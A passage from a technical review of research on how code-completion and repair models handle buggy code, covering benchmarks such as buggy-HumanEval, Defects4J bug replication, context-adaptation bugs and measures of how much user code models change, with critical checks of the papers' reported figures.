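| b-MBPP, StarCoder | 14.2% | 40.5% | 41.8% | 43.9% |
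| b2-MBPP, CodeGen-2B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| b2-MBPP, StarCoder | 13.8% | 40.5% | 41.0% | 42.6% |

On Buggy-FixEval, the only one of the four benchmarks with mistakes that people made unintentionally, the iterative model's lead over deletion was only 1.0 to 3.0 points across all models. The large gains for small models occurred where the test bugs came from the same kinds of change as the training bugs. A later experiment on repairing complete functions suggests that training on worked examples generally has this weakness. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, found that models trained this way overfitted to the kinds of planted bug they had seen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it the answer, worked better on unfamiliar kinds.

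Some of the gain may be unrelated to bugs, because the training covered thousands of contest problems and most of MBPP, and the deletion baseline used models without that extra training. Wang and colleagues do not report how the trained models perform when given the description alone, which would be a fairer comparison. The extra training could account for all of StarCoder's lead over deletion, which is between 1.9 and 3.4 points.

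It is also unclear how much the repeated rounds contribute. The iterative model beat the one-pass model in every case, by 1.2 to 3.8 points, but it had a second phase of training as well as three attempts.

Training a model to rewrite as it completes has a clearer advantage over repair afterwards when a draft contains two bugs. With InCoder-6B, the score for repair afterwards fell from 19.2% on b-MBPP to 4.9% on b2-MBPP, since RealiT can replace only one token, while the iterative model's score fell from 23.3% to 21.3%. The iterative score dropped more with CodeGen-2B, by about a quarter.

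The type of bug matters for a similar reason. In a comparison using CodeGen-2B, repairing the code after completion had an exceptionally low pass rate when the bug was a missing keyword, condition or branch. In these cases, RealiT has no wrong token to replace, and line rewriting has difficulty finding a faulty line. A model that writes the whole program can restore the missing code without first locating where it belongs.

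### Less damage to correct drafts

Wang and colleagues also gave the models correct prefixes. Training cost them some accuracy here, though much less than the older remedies did.

| Problems and model | Naive completion | Line rewriting | Repair afterwards | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen-2B | 54.9% | 49.6% | 22.7% | 52.1% |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-16B | 63.4% | 51.5% | 24.2% | 59.7% |
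| FixEval, CodeGen-2B | 37.8% | 31.0% | 19.4% | 37.2% |
| FixEval, CodeGen-16B | 50.2% | 32.7% | 20.9% | 45.9% |

By the break-even formula used for the older remedies, the iterative version of CodeGen-2B is worth using if more than about 14% of drafts contain a reversed operator, or more than about 10% contain a human mistake. For CodeGen-16B, the thresholds are 19% and 23%. The 10% threshold could easily change because it depends on a loss of only 0.6 points on correct drafts.

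For CodeGen-2B on HumanEval problems, line rewriting scores 4.5 points higher than the iterative model on buggy prefixes and 2.5 points lower on correct ones, so the iterative model has the higher average when fewer than about 36% of prefixes are buggy.

Two of the CodeGen-2B scores for the older remedies are lower here than Dinh and colleagues reported in 2023. Line rewriting on correct FixEval prefixes scores 31.0% instead of 37.0%, and repair after completion on HumanEval scores 22.7% instead of 27.7%. If the 37.0% figure is used, line rewriting lowers the score on correct FixEval prefixes barely more than the iterative model does.

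### How much of the user's code survives

If deletion scores nearly as well as a trained model, the main reason to train is to keep the programmer's own code. Wang and colleagues measured this with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences two texts share. They scored only programs that passed the tests, comparing each with the reference solution. With CodeGen-16B, the iterative model's programs scored higher on all four benchmarks than those written after deletion.

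The comparison is indirect because it measures similarity to the reference solution, which differs from the user's draft at the bug and includes an ending the user never wrote. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because a program written from scratch has no clear boundary between the rewritten draft and the new code. But a model trained on MBPP solutions may produce code that resembles a held-out solution partly because it has learned their style. The score also covers only the problems each method solved, and the two methods solved different sets.

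Zhu and colleagues use a more direct measure for complete programs. They plant one or two small bugs in a correct function, so the smallest repair is known. Let d be the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one program into another, divided by the length of the longer program. Then

excess edit = d(model's repair, faulty program) − d(smallest repair, faulty program)

Excess edit is the fraction of a function's tokens that a model changes beyond what the smallest repair would change. If a 40-token function has one wrong operator, the smallest repair changes 0.025 of the tokens. A model that replaces nine tokens changes 0.225, so its excess edit is 0.2. Zhu and colleagues prefer this measure to scores based on shared sequences, which can be high when the style is similar even if the model has rewritten far more than necessary. Three experienced programmers compared pairs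 of repairs, and in 96.9% of the pairs with a clear majority verdict, the majority judged the repair with the lower excess edit more faithful to the original.

By this measure, recent models often change too much. In one function with a one-line mistake, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks that no test required. Across 50 model settings, asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible when repairing it reduced the average excess edit from 0.195 to 0.131. The pass rate also rose by 2.3 points, so keeping the user's code need not reduce correctness. Stoica and colleagues usually saw the opposite, but their prompts threatened penalties.

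### Changing code that nobody asked to change

Even a correct and minimal repair may be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users generally do not expect a completion tool to overwrite their code. They regard how the tool should behave as a design problem as well as a scientific one.

Editors have since moved towards tools that suggest changes to existing lines. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) defined the task as using a programmer's recent edits to predict where the next change will be and what it will be. *NES* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, where it serves over 20,000 developers. The paper reports an effective acceptance rate of 43.44% for the tool's edits, which means many programmers accept changes they did not request. But the suggestions include routine edits as well as corrections,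 and a developer has to press Tab to apply one.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) illustrates the choice between completion and repair. A programmer working on code about penguins and fish had typed `Fa`. The older version of Copilot, an assistant built into code editors, always tried completion first and extended this to `FastingPenguin`. A newer model that can both complete and edit changed `Fa` to `Fish`.

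They also found that programmers dismissed suggested edits more readily than plain completions, and they argue that it is sometimes best to suggest no edit, even when a correct one exists. In an experiment with Copilot users, the newer model and changes to its display reduced dismissed suggestions per user by about 10%, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When they kept the model fixed and stopped showing suggestions that the user had already ignored, dismissals fell by 22.4%. How and when an editor presents a repair, which pass rates don't measure, may therefore matter as much as whether the model can write one.

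### Two sets of scores for CodeGen-16B

The scores for CodeGen-16B differ so much between the 2023 and 2024 papers that they support different conclusions about model size.

| CodeGen-16B | Buggy-HumanEval, 2023 | Buggy-HumanEval, 2024 | Buggy-FixEval, 2023 | Buggy-FixEval, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, reference prefix | 68.9% | 63.4% | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| Naive, buggy prefix | 4.4% | 17.5% | 8.0% | 16.4% |
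| Deletion | 20.2% | 30.4% | 17.6% | 28.2% |
| Line rewriting | 24.3% | 24.5% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| Repair afterwards | 24.1% | 27.1% | 7.7% | 18.3% |
| Share of reference score that survives | 6.4% | 27.6% | 16.2% | 32.7% |

Both papers use 100 samples per prefix, the same number of items and the same averaging by problem, but their sampling settings may differ. Dinh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for CodeGen. Wang and colleagues say they used the Hugging Face library's default settings unless otherwise specified, and the usual default temperature there is 1.0.

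Temperature alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A higher temperature makes unusual endings more common, which could help after a buggy prefix, where the usual ending is wrong. But it normally makes programs written from scratch less reliable, so it is unlikely to explain why the deletion scores rose by more than 10 points. A lower temperature could explain that rise, but then the HumanEval score after correct prefixes should also have risen, and it fell by 5.5 points.

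The scores for CodeGen-2B and InCoder-6B after buggy prefixes match the 2023 scores to the last decimal. New random samples would rarely produce identical scores, so Wang and colleagues probably reused the old results for these models and ran CodeGen-16B themselves. If so, the small and large models in their table may have been run under different settings.

The released code doesn't show which scores are right. The instructions from Dinh and colleagues list the two smaller CodeGen models and both InCoder models, but not CodeGen-16B. They also mention a large and a small version of each dataset, so one of the runs may have used a different version. The instructions from Wang and colleagues give no temperature. Someone would have to run the model again to find out.

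Based on the 2023 scores, a larger model seemed to do little better than a smaller one after a buggy prefix. With the 2024 score, CodeGen-16B outscores CodeGen-2B on buggy-HumanEval by 14.4 points instead of 1.3, and its score is more than a quarter of its reference score. StarCoder, which is about the same size as CodeGen-16B, scored 18.2%, which is consistent with the 2024 score, but the same experimenters produced that result, and the same unknown cause could have affected it.

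The best of the older remedies also differs between the two papers. On buggy-HumanEval with CodeGen-16B, line rewriting did about 4 points better than deletion in the 2023 paper and about 6 points worse in the 2024 paper. In both papers, however, CodeGen-16B scored higher with no partial code than with naive completion of a buggy prefix, by 9.6 to 15.8 points depending on the paper and benchmark.

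## Defects4J and the completion of lines where a real bug once stood

In the benchmarks so far, the code given to the model already contains the mistake. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead gives models real Java code that stops just before a line where a programmer once made a mistake, and checks whether they write the same faulty line.

The code comes from Defects4J 2.0, which stores bugs from open-source Java projects together with the programmers' fixes. Guo and colleagues count 697 bugs from 16 projects. They kept the 546 whose fixes change existing lines, because a fix that only adds or deletes code gives no pair of buggy and fixed lines to compare. If the buggy line was line 50 of a file, for example, they gave the model the first 49 lines, asked for only the continuation, and looked at the first line it wrote.

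The faulty and fixed versions of a Defects4J file are normally identical up to the point where the prompt ends, so the prompt contains no planted bug for the model to work around or repair. A model that writes the historical bug has introduced it itself. In buggy-HumanEval, by contrast, the prompt already contains a reversed operator, and a model fails by writing an ending that would have been correct with the original operator.

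In one example, the programmer should have set the variable `iterator2` to `p2.getPathIterator(null)` but wrote `p1.getPathIterator(null)`. GPT-3.5 wrote `p1` too.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues also had the models complete 546 ordinary lines. They took these from the same files where possible and matched them by kind of statement. For example, they paired an `if` line that once had a bug with an `if` line that had not.

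### Scoring a line by its resemblance to two others

Guo and colleagues did not run tests, because a file that stops after one new line is not a working program. They measured how closely the model's line s resembles a stored line t:

score(s, t) = (LCS(s, t) + LED(s, t)) / 2

LCS is the length of the longest series of characters that both lines contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the longer line. LED is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to that length. The two `getPathIterator` expressions have 24 characters each and differ in one, so LCS and LED are both 23/24, and the score is about 0.96.

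Each line gets one score against the buggy version and one against the fixed version, which together determine its category.

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Correct-identical | The line matches the fixed version exactly |
| Bug-identical | The line matches the buggy version exactly |
| Correct-close | Both scores are at least 0.4, and the score against the fixed version is higher |
| Bug-close | Both scores are at least 0.4, and the score against the buggy version is higher |
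| Non-compliant | Both scores are below 0.4 |

The rules do not classify every line. `p3.getPathIterator(null)` is equally close to both versions, and a line that scores 0.5 against one version and 0.35 against the other fits no category. Guo and colleagues do not explain how they sorted such lines.

A more serious problem is that a "correct-close" line can be wrong. The misspelling in `p2.getPathIterator(nul)` would probably stop the program from compiling, but the line counts as correct-close because it scores 0.96 against the fix and 0.92 against the bug. The threshold of 0.4 is also lenient for short lines. For example, `return result;` scores about 0.61 against `return false;`. Conversely, a good solution may count as non-compliant. If a model stores a value in a new variable on its first line and uses it properly on the next, the first line may resemble neither stored version.

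Guo and colleagues could have avoided some of this by putting the rest of the original file back after the new line and running the project's tests. That would have shown whether a near match works, at least where the new line fits the code below it.

To check the score against human judgment, ten volunteers, a mix of graduate students and professional developers, each sorted 30 completions. The score matched their sorting in 251 of 300 cases (83.7%). Two existing measures of code similarity matched it less often (78.3% and 61.0%). The check covered only the three categories without an exact match, where judgment is needed.

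The score agreed with the volunteers on 38 of the 41 lines they considered closer to the bug, but on only 76 of the 103 they considered closer to the fix, so it may undercount near-correct lines. Like the score, the volunteers' ratings measured resemblance, so their agreement does not show that the lines would work.

### About as many old bugs as fixes

The table gives the number of lines in each category, out of 546 per model. The last column shows the number of exact matches on the 546 ordinary lines.

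| Model | Fixed line, exact | Buggy line, exact | Closer to fix | Closer to bug | Neither | Ordinary line, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 26 | 32 | 185 | 183 |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 101 | 87 | 142 | 248 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 107 | 95 | 218 | 163 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 42 | 76 | 105 | 266 | 142 |
| Gemma-7B | 34 | 18 | 88 | 102 | 304 | 101 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 27 | 64 | 88 | 333 | 85 |
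| CodeGen-350M | 30 | 26 | 97 | 119 | 274 | 91 |

Counting exact and close matches together, the models wrote an average of 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones each. The other 246 lines resembled neither version. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model is about as likely to write buggy code as correct code in these places.

The near-equal split is weaker evidence than it seems. A fix often changes only a few characters, so a line that resembles the fixed version usually resembles the buggy one almost as much. Small differences unrelated to the bug, such as a longer variable name, can then determine which version a near miss resembles more. A model with no tendency to repeat old bugs could easily produce a nearly even split. The exact matches are more informative, and more of them reproduce the fixed line (495) than the buggy one (415).

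GPT-4o had the most exact matches of both kinds. It reproduced the fixed line in 27.66% of cases and the buggy line in 27.84%.

All seven models matched ordinary lines more often than fixed ones. GPT-4 matched 29.85% of ordinary lines and 12.27% of fixed ones. Part of this gap exists because bug sites have two plausible lines, the buggy one and the fixed one, while other places have only one. If an exact copy of either counts, GPT-4 scores 23% at bug sites, much closer to its score on ordinary lines. The rest of the gap may reflect harder code, since programmers had already made mistakes in these places.

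Guo and colleagues also sorted the lines by type of statement. Variable declarations had 2.62 correct lines for every buggy one, while method calls had 2.14 buggy lines for every correct one. They suggest that method calls are harder because the model must get the name, the arguments and the context right. But the figure for method calls is based on only 10 correct and 21 buggy lines from all seven models. The breakdown also doesn't match the main results. Its counts for GPT-3.5 add up to 134 correct and 104 buggy lines, while the main results give 226 and 178.

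### The 44.44% figure

According to the abstract, 44.44% of the bugs the models make "are completely identical to the pre-fix version". The introduction and conclusion repeat the figure, but it does not follow from the main results. Of the 1,043 buggy lines the models wrote, 415 (39.8%) were exact copies of the historical bug. Averaging the seven models' separate percentages gives 36.7%. Guo and colleagues do not show how they reached 44.44%, which could come from an earlier run or a different selection of models.

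The share also varies widely between models, at 82.61% for GPT-4o, 51.12% for GPT-3.5 and 15.00% for Gemma-7B. GPT-4o alone produced more than a third of the exact copies, and without it the pooled share falls to 30.6%.

Of the 184 GPT-4o lines classed as buggy, 152 (82.61%) were exact copies of the historical bug. Those copies make up 27.84% of all 546 attempts. Guo and colleagues confuse the two percentages at one point, where they write that nearly 28% of the bugs GPT-4o produces are identical to historical ones.

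A model can also have a high share because it wrote few near misses, meaning lines that were closer to the bug but didn't match it. GPT-4o wrote only 32 of these, while GPT-4 wrote 95.

### An earlier test on Codex

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) reports a test of Codex very similar to the study by Guo and colleagues, although they describe theirs as the first on completing bug-prone code. The test used 16,899 simple, stupid bugs, which are mistakes within a single statement, from Java projects. The Davinci version of Codex wrote the known bug almost twice as often as the known fix (4,452 times versus 2,267).

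Guo and colleagues found a slight difference in exact matches in the opposite direction. Newer models or a different selection of bugs could explain the discrepancy. Defects4J is also unusually well known, so its fixes may appear in training data more often than fixes to ordinary bugs. The results for single Java statements in *Model See, Model Do?* are closer to those for Codex.

Adding comments to the prompt lowered Codex's ratio of bugs to fixes. This suggests that describing the intended behavior just above the cursor may help users of completion tools, even when the code above is already correct.

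### Memory or a misleading context

Guo and colleagues attribute the exact copies to memorised training data. Public repositories keep the history of each file, so a model may train on a bug as well as its fix. But a model could also write the bug without having seen it, because the preceding code makes the wrong line look natural. The name `iterator2` suggests an `iterator1` came before it. Someone who copies the line for `iterator1` and changes only the variable's name produces this bug, and a model can make the same mistake.

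There is good evidence that some models have memorised parts of Defects4J. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) tested how often open models exactly predicted the next five tokens in the fixed files from five collections of bugs and in files from repositories created in 2024. Every model family did best on Defects4J. A 6-billion-parameter version of CodeGen was right 82% of the time there, 34 percentage points more often than on the new repositories. Given the opening lines of one Defects4J function, it wrote the next 12 lines word for word, including the comments.

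The signs were much weaker in Llama 3.1 70B, a newer model. Ramos and colleagues also measured the average negative log-likelihood of each collection, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. For CodeGen, it was 3.82 times as high on GitBug-Java, a newer collection of Java bugs, as on Defects4J, while for Llama it was only 1.27 times as high. They attribute this to the far larger amount of text in Llama's training, which reduces the influence of any one file.

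These results don't show where the historical bugs come from. Ramos and colleagues tested only fixed files, and a model that has memorised the fixed file should write the fix. They also found that models predicted 47% of five-token sequences exactly in the new Java repositories, because much code follows common patterns. A model can therefore reproduce a short line exactly without having memorised it.

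The best evidence on GPT-4o comes from a second dataset, ConDefects. Its faults date from October 2021 to September 2023 and are less likely to be in the training data. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on this dataset and report results for two models.

| Model | Defects4J, fixed line | Defects4J, buggy line | ConDefects, fixed line | ConDefects, buggy line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 27.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
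| Gemma-7B | 6.2% | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.9% |

GPT-4o's exact matches fell from 55.5% of lines on Defects4J to 17.3% on ConDefects, while Gemma's rose from 9.5% to 13.5%. If the ConDefects lines were just harder to predict, Gemma should have done worse too. The fall therefore suggests that GPT-4o had memorised much of Defects4J, both bugs and fixes. Exact copies made up 82.6% of GPT-4o's buggy lines on Defects4J but only 20.6% on ConDefects, close to Gemma's 19.4%.

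Guo and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4o still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones on ConDefects (29.86% against 28.54%). They take this as a sign that the problem is not specific to older bugs. But most of those lines only resemble the buggy or correct line without matching it exactly, so the same doubt about the even split applies. Among exact matches on ConDefects, GPT-4o wrote the fix almost twice as often as the bug, and Gemma also wrote the fix more often.

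On ConDefects, more near misses resemble the bug than the fix, by 450 to 330 for GPT-4o and 465 to 262 for Gemma. A misleading context would produce this difference, since a programmer about to make a mistake may already have written code that leads up to it. The score could also account for part of the difference, because it recognized near-bugs more reliably than near-fixes in the human check.

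The Codex results give the context explanation some further support. Completions that matched the bug and completions that matched the fix had similar likelihoods, as one would expect if both lines looked like natural continuations. However, a model that had memorised both versions could give the same result. The effect of comments is similarly ambiguous, because they may make the right line more plausible or may interfere with recall by making the prompt look different from the memorised file.

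Neither account easily explains one result for GPT-4o. It reproduced one of the two stored versions in 55.5% of the buggy places, but reproduced only 33.5% of the ordinary lines, most of which presumably came from the same files. The other six models did better on ordinary lines than in the buggy places, even when an exact copy of either version counted as a match. If GPT-4o remembered the files, it should have done well on the ordinary lines too. It may have seen the bugs and fixes on their own, in the many datasets and papers on program repair that use Defects4J. Or the runs may have differed, because the breakdown by statement includes only 103 correct and 94 buggy lines for GPT-4o instead of 177 and 184.

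Memorization is thus a likely explanation for much of GPT-4o's score on Defects4J, but it isn't needed to explain the results of a model like Gemma, which reproduced the historical bug in 18 of 546 attempts. A more direct test would rewrite each file without changing what it does, for example by renaming its variables. A model should then produce far fewer historical bugs if it had been reciting the file, but not if the logic of the code had misled it. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) proposes a related approach for program repair.

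Guo and colleagues varied the amount of code before the cut for GPT-3.5. The model's tendency towards the buggy version became clearer as the context grew. This fits both explanations, since a longer passage is easier to recognize and also gives the model more code to imitate.

### Reasoning models and choosing among candidates

Guo and colleagues left reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, out of the main comparison because they are too slow for completion in an editor. They tested one, DeepSeek-R1, separately. It wrote the fixed line exactly in 13.92% of cases and the buggy line in 11.90%, close to GPT-4's results. In total, it wrote 192 correct lines and 178 buggy ones. On ordinary lines, it matched 29.85% exactly, the same as GPT-4.

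They also tried generating several candidate lines and choosing among them, in three ways:

- Majority voting picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others.
- Prompting shows the candidates to a language model and asks it for the best one.
- A selection model, trained on 103,585 Java patches, estimates which candidate is least likely to be defective.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues took the candidates from the seven models at the same temperature and repeated this at 16 temperatures. The table gives the averages. The share in the last column excludes lines that resembled neither version.

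| Method | Correct lines, out of 546 | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 166 | 51.0% |
| Prompting | 149 | 48.9% |
| Selection model | 114 | 47.5% |

None of these improves on a good single model. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-3.5 alone produced 209 correct lines (55.1%), while voting produced 188 (51.1%).

Voting can choose a bug when several models make the same mistake. It filters out lines that differ markedly from the other candidates, and a historical bug usually doesn't. For example, suppose two candidates use `p1.getPathIterator(null)` and one uses `p2` instead. Each `p1` line has an average similarity of 0.98 to the other two candidates, compared with 0.96 for the `p2` line, so voting chooses the buggy `p1` line.

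Choosing among one model's outputs at different temperatures gave much the same result, with voting again averaging 51%. Guo and colleagues write that prompting reached 57.5% with GPT-3.5, but their detailed results give 50.7%. The selection model reached the highest share of any method, 58.0%, at a temperature of 1.5. The models' output was so erratic at that temperature that only 119 of the 546 chosen lines resembled either version, and 69 of those counted as correct. A user would have received more correct lines from GPT-3.5 alone, which wrote 151 at the same temperature.

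## Newer models given flawed code in the tests of 2026

There appear to be no published scores on buggy-HumanEval or buggy-FixEval for the instruction-tuned and reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and the b-MBPP scores from 2024 cover only older models. Dinh and colleagues measured the fall from 54.9% to 3.1% on CodeGen-2B, not on the assistants people use now. Guo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on Java lines, but they cut the code just before the bug, so their results don't measure how the model completes buggy code.

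Newer models have received flawed code in related tasks, where they write out a whole function or program and may change any line, so they never have to keep a faulty prefix. Some prompts also tell the model that the code is wrong. Both differences should make these tasks easier than naive completion, and scores on one kind of task do not show how well a model would do on the other.

### Code that was correct somewhere else

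*Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied context adaptation bugs, which arise when a programmer reuses code that was correct in its original program but is wrong in the new one. Like potential bugs, they depend on both the faulty line and the code around it.

Their first example is a class that stores several yes-or-no settings in one number, with one binary digit for each. Say that 1 means "may read" and 2 means "may write". The programmer asks a search engine or an assistant how to combine two status values and gets a function like this:

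```python
def add(states, new):
    return states + new
```

All four models in the study kept the plus sign in a class that needs the bitwise OR operator, `|`, to combine permissions. The class represents read permission as 1, write permission as 2, and both as 3. Adding 2 to 1 correctly gives 3, but granting read permission a second time adds 1 to 1 and gives 2, which replaces read permission with write permission. Bitwise OR would keep the value at 1.

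GPT-4o gave the plus sign a probability of 100%, but it wrote the correct operator when that position held a blank or a minus sign. A minus sign conflicts with the request to combine two values, so the mistake is visible within the function. The plus sign looks correct without the rest of the class, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the name `add` made it more convincing.

### The four steps of CtxBugGen

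CtxBugGen, the framework Zhang and colleagues built to produce such bugs, relies on the fact that a model without access to the surrounding class often writes plausible code that does not fit it. The status example illustrates the steps.

1. Select the kinds of adaptation to test. From 33 papers on code reuse, Zhang and colleagues took four: a function's inputs and outputs, its behavior, the names it refers to, and the libraries it uses. The wrong operator in `add` is a matter of behavior.
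2. Hide part of a correct function. They started from 410 methods in ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes with tests, and wrote ten rules that replace one sort of element with blanks. One rule hides every operator, so `states | new` loses its `|`.
3. Ask a model to fill the blanks without showing it the class. It sees only the description and the incomplete function, and for "combine two status values" a plus sign is a reasonable guess. Zhang and colleagues first rename the variables, so that a model cannot simply recite the published ClassEval solution.
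4. Put the function back into its class and run the tests. CtxBugGen keeps a version only if it fails there and differs from the correct solution at the blanks. A test that adds the same status twice would expose the plus sign.

The result is 3,683 faulty functions. The paper's introduction gives 3,683 as the number of bugs, but its detailed counts add up to 6,665 bugs because one function can have several. In a manual check of 348 functions, 90.8% met all the criteria. Most of the others had a bug that was visible without the class.

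### A drop of up to 30%, in relative terms

Zhang and colleagues gave each model the requirement, the function to reuse and the rest of the class, and asked it to adapt the function. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, in versions from November 2024 to July 2025. None is a reasoning model, so the study leaves out the strongest models of 2026.

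The study reports both pass@1 and a resolution rate, which is the share of bugs where the model's code exactly matches the correct solution, so a valid correction that differs from that solution does not count.

Kimi-K2 did best, with a pass@1 of 55.93% and a resolution rate of 52.47%, averaged over the bugs from all four bug-generating models. The other three were within two percentage points of it on both measures. Bugs in a function's behavior were by far the hardest. No model averaged more than 36.65% pass@1 on them or resolved more than 27.24%, while pass@1 was around 68% to 70% for bugs in inputs and outputs and for bugs in names.

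To measure how much harm the bugs did, Zhang and colleagues replaced each one with a blank and ran the models again. This table covers the bugs each model had generated itself.

| Model | Pass@1, blank | Pass@1, bug | Relative drop | Resolved, blank | Resolved, bug | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 53.2% | 22.5% | 71.3% | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.1% | 53.2% | 25.1% | 71.7% | 52.1% | 27.4% |
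| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 71.9% | 54.7% | 23.9% | 71.6% | 50.5% | 29.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 70.8% | 55.8% | 21.2% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 23.6% |

The "up to 30%" drop in performance reported in the abstract is the relative fall in GPT-4o's resolution rate, which fell by 21.2 percentage points, or 29.7% of its original value. Pass@1 fell by 15 to 18 points. The "more than 50%" in the 2023 paper's abstract is in percentage points, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

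Zhang and colleagues point out that the blank also shows the model where to make a change. The oracle in the line-rewriting experiment of 2023 gave similar help. Part of the drop comes from losing this help, so the researchers made a second comparison, with ordinary bugs in the same places.

One of these cases is a card game that needs four random numbers. The version with a context adaptation bug draws five and then checks that there are five, which is consistent but wrong for this game. The version with an ordinary bug draws three but checks for five, so it contradicts itself. The models missed the first bug and corrected the second. Across the functions for which both versions exist, pass@1 was 4.0 to 6.4 points higher with the ordinary bug, and the resolution rate was 15 to 18 points higher. Even with ordinary bugs, pass@1 was only 51% to 57%.

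The smaller gap in pass@1 suggests that difficulty finding the bug caused much of the original drop, although this comparison covers fewer functions. Renaming the variables probably made the bug harder to find. Zhang and colleagues also renamed them in the test itself, to prevent recall, but a tool in a real editor would have names like `states` among its clues.

After an adjustment for overall ability, each of the four models also ranked last on the bugs it had generated. Random rankings would produce this result one time in 256. The effect is small, with scores on these bugs 0.1 to 1.6 points below the models' own averages, but it is a drawback for anyone who asks an assistant to extend code it wrote.

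### Bugs that the models copied

Four annotators read 1,250 adaptations that had failed both the tests and the comparison with the correct code. In nearly 60% of them, the model copied the bug into its answer unchanged. In up to 30%, depending on the model, it changed the faulty code without fixing it, and in up to 9.65% it fixed the bug but introduced another elsewhere.

These figures are shares of the failed attempts. About 45% of all attempts failed the tests, so copied bugs can make up at most about 27% of all attempts. Identical endings after correct and buggy prefixes were far more common among CodeGen-2B's failures, but CodeGen-2B could not edit the earlier lines. The newer models kept faulty lines that they could have edited.

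The newer models also gave high probability to the bugs they copied, with an average of 0.983 per token. Line rewriting looks for tokens with low probability, so it would help little with such bugs.

Zhang and colleagues then asked for explanations in 50 of these cases. In 49, the model did not identify the bug. One function checked whether a standard deviation was zero, but the method that supplied the value could also return `None`, and the model answered that the code was correct and so needed no adaptation. In the remaining case, it found and corrected the bug, perhaps because writing the explanation helped. The models' main difficulty was therefore noticing the mismatch rather than correcting it.

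### Repairing a contest program or replacing it

Stoica and colleagues removed part of that difficulty by telling the models that the program was wrong. They wanted to know what the models then did with the user's code, since a program that passes may be a local repair or a new solution that has little to do with the draft.

They collected about 3,000 submissions from seven Codeforces users and paired each rejected program with the same user's next accepted one. They dropped pairs that were less than 60% similar, where the user had probably started again, which left 567. Their measure of similarity counts the lines c that stay the same, the lines d that someone deletes and the lines a that someone adds:

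similarity = c / (c + d + a)

The similarity measure ignores indentation, blank lines and comments, and counts a changed line as one deletion and one addition. If a user corrects one line of a 20-line program, the similarity is 19/21, or about 0.90. If a model changes five lines, it is 15/25, or 0.60. Dividing the model's similarity by the user's gives a ratio of about 0.66. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model stayed as close to the draft as the user did.

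This measure counts deletions, so a model that deletes 10 of a program's 20 lines and adds none scores 10/20. An earlier measure would have given that model 10/10, because it divided the number of preserved lines by the length of the repaired program. The new measure also compares the output with the user's own faulty program, whereas the BLEU scores of Wang and colleagues compared outputs with a reference solution.

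The next table covers the 115 test submissions where the user's own correction was smallest (a similarity of at least 0.9). The stricter prompt came from GEPA, a tool that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise a score.

| Model | Ratio, simple prompt | Solved | Ratio, stricter prompt | Solved | Solved from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.64 | 73% | 0.61 | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.72 | 89% | 0.76 | 83% | 90% |
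| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.76 | 63% | 0.88 | 58% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.83 | 95% | 0.93 | 90% | 93% |

In all four settings, the models changed more of the code than the users had, even though the prompt asked for as few changes as possible. Most of the results were still edits of the given code rather than new programs. Solutions written from scratch had a ratio of only 0.09 or 0.10, which came from shared libraries and standard opening lines.

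An average can still include some complete rewrites. GPT-5.1's average of 0.83 could mean that nearly every repair was a little too large, or that 81% were as small as the user's and 19% were complete rewrites. Stoica and colleagues report that the models sometimes produced entirely new solutions.

A high ratio is not good in itself, because the averages include failed repairs. A model that returned the faulty program untouched would have a similarity of 1 and a ratio above 1. Where users had made larger corrections (a similarity of 0.6 to 0.7), GPT-5.1 reached a ratio of 1.20 with the stricter prompt, so it changed less than the users did. It solved 77% of those submissions, compared with 97% when it wrote the programs from scratch. The score that guided GEPA accounts for both correctness and the size of the change. It is zero if the program fails any test, and otherwise equals the ratio,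 capped at 1. A passing replacement scores about 0.1, and a passing local repair scores close to 1.

Reasoning mainly improved GPT-5.1's correctness. In the table, it raised the share of problems solved with the simple prompt by 32 points but the ratio by only 0.07. The high scores for code written from scratch may partly reflect memorization, since Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that models often train on Codeforces problems.

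### Which of the changes were necessary

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) plants bugs with known corrections, so it can show whether each changed line had to change, which line similarity cannot. Its recall is the share of planted bugs that a model fixes, and its precision is the share of the model's edited lines that a working repair needed. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both while editing ten lines, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. The published scores make a small allowance for valid repairs slightly longer than the known ones.

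The benchmark's harder set has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, almost half of them from software repositories. The models were prompted to make minimal edits.

| Model | Passed the tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
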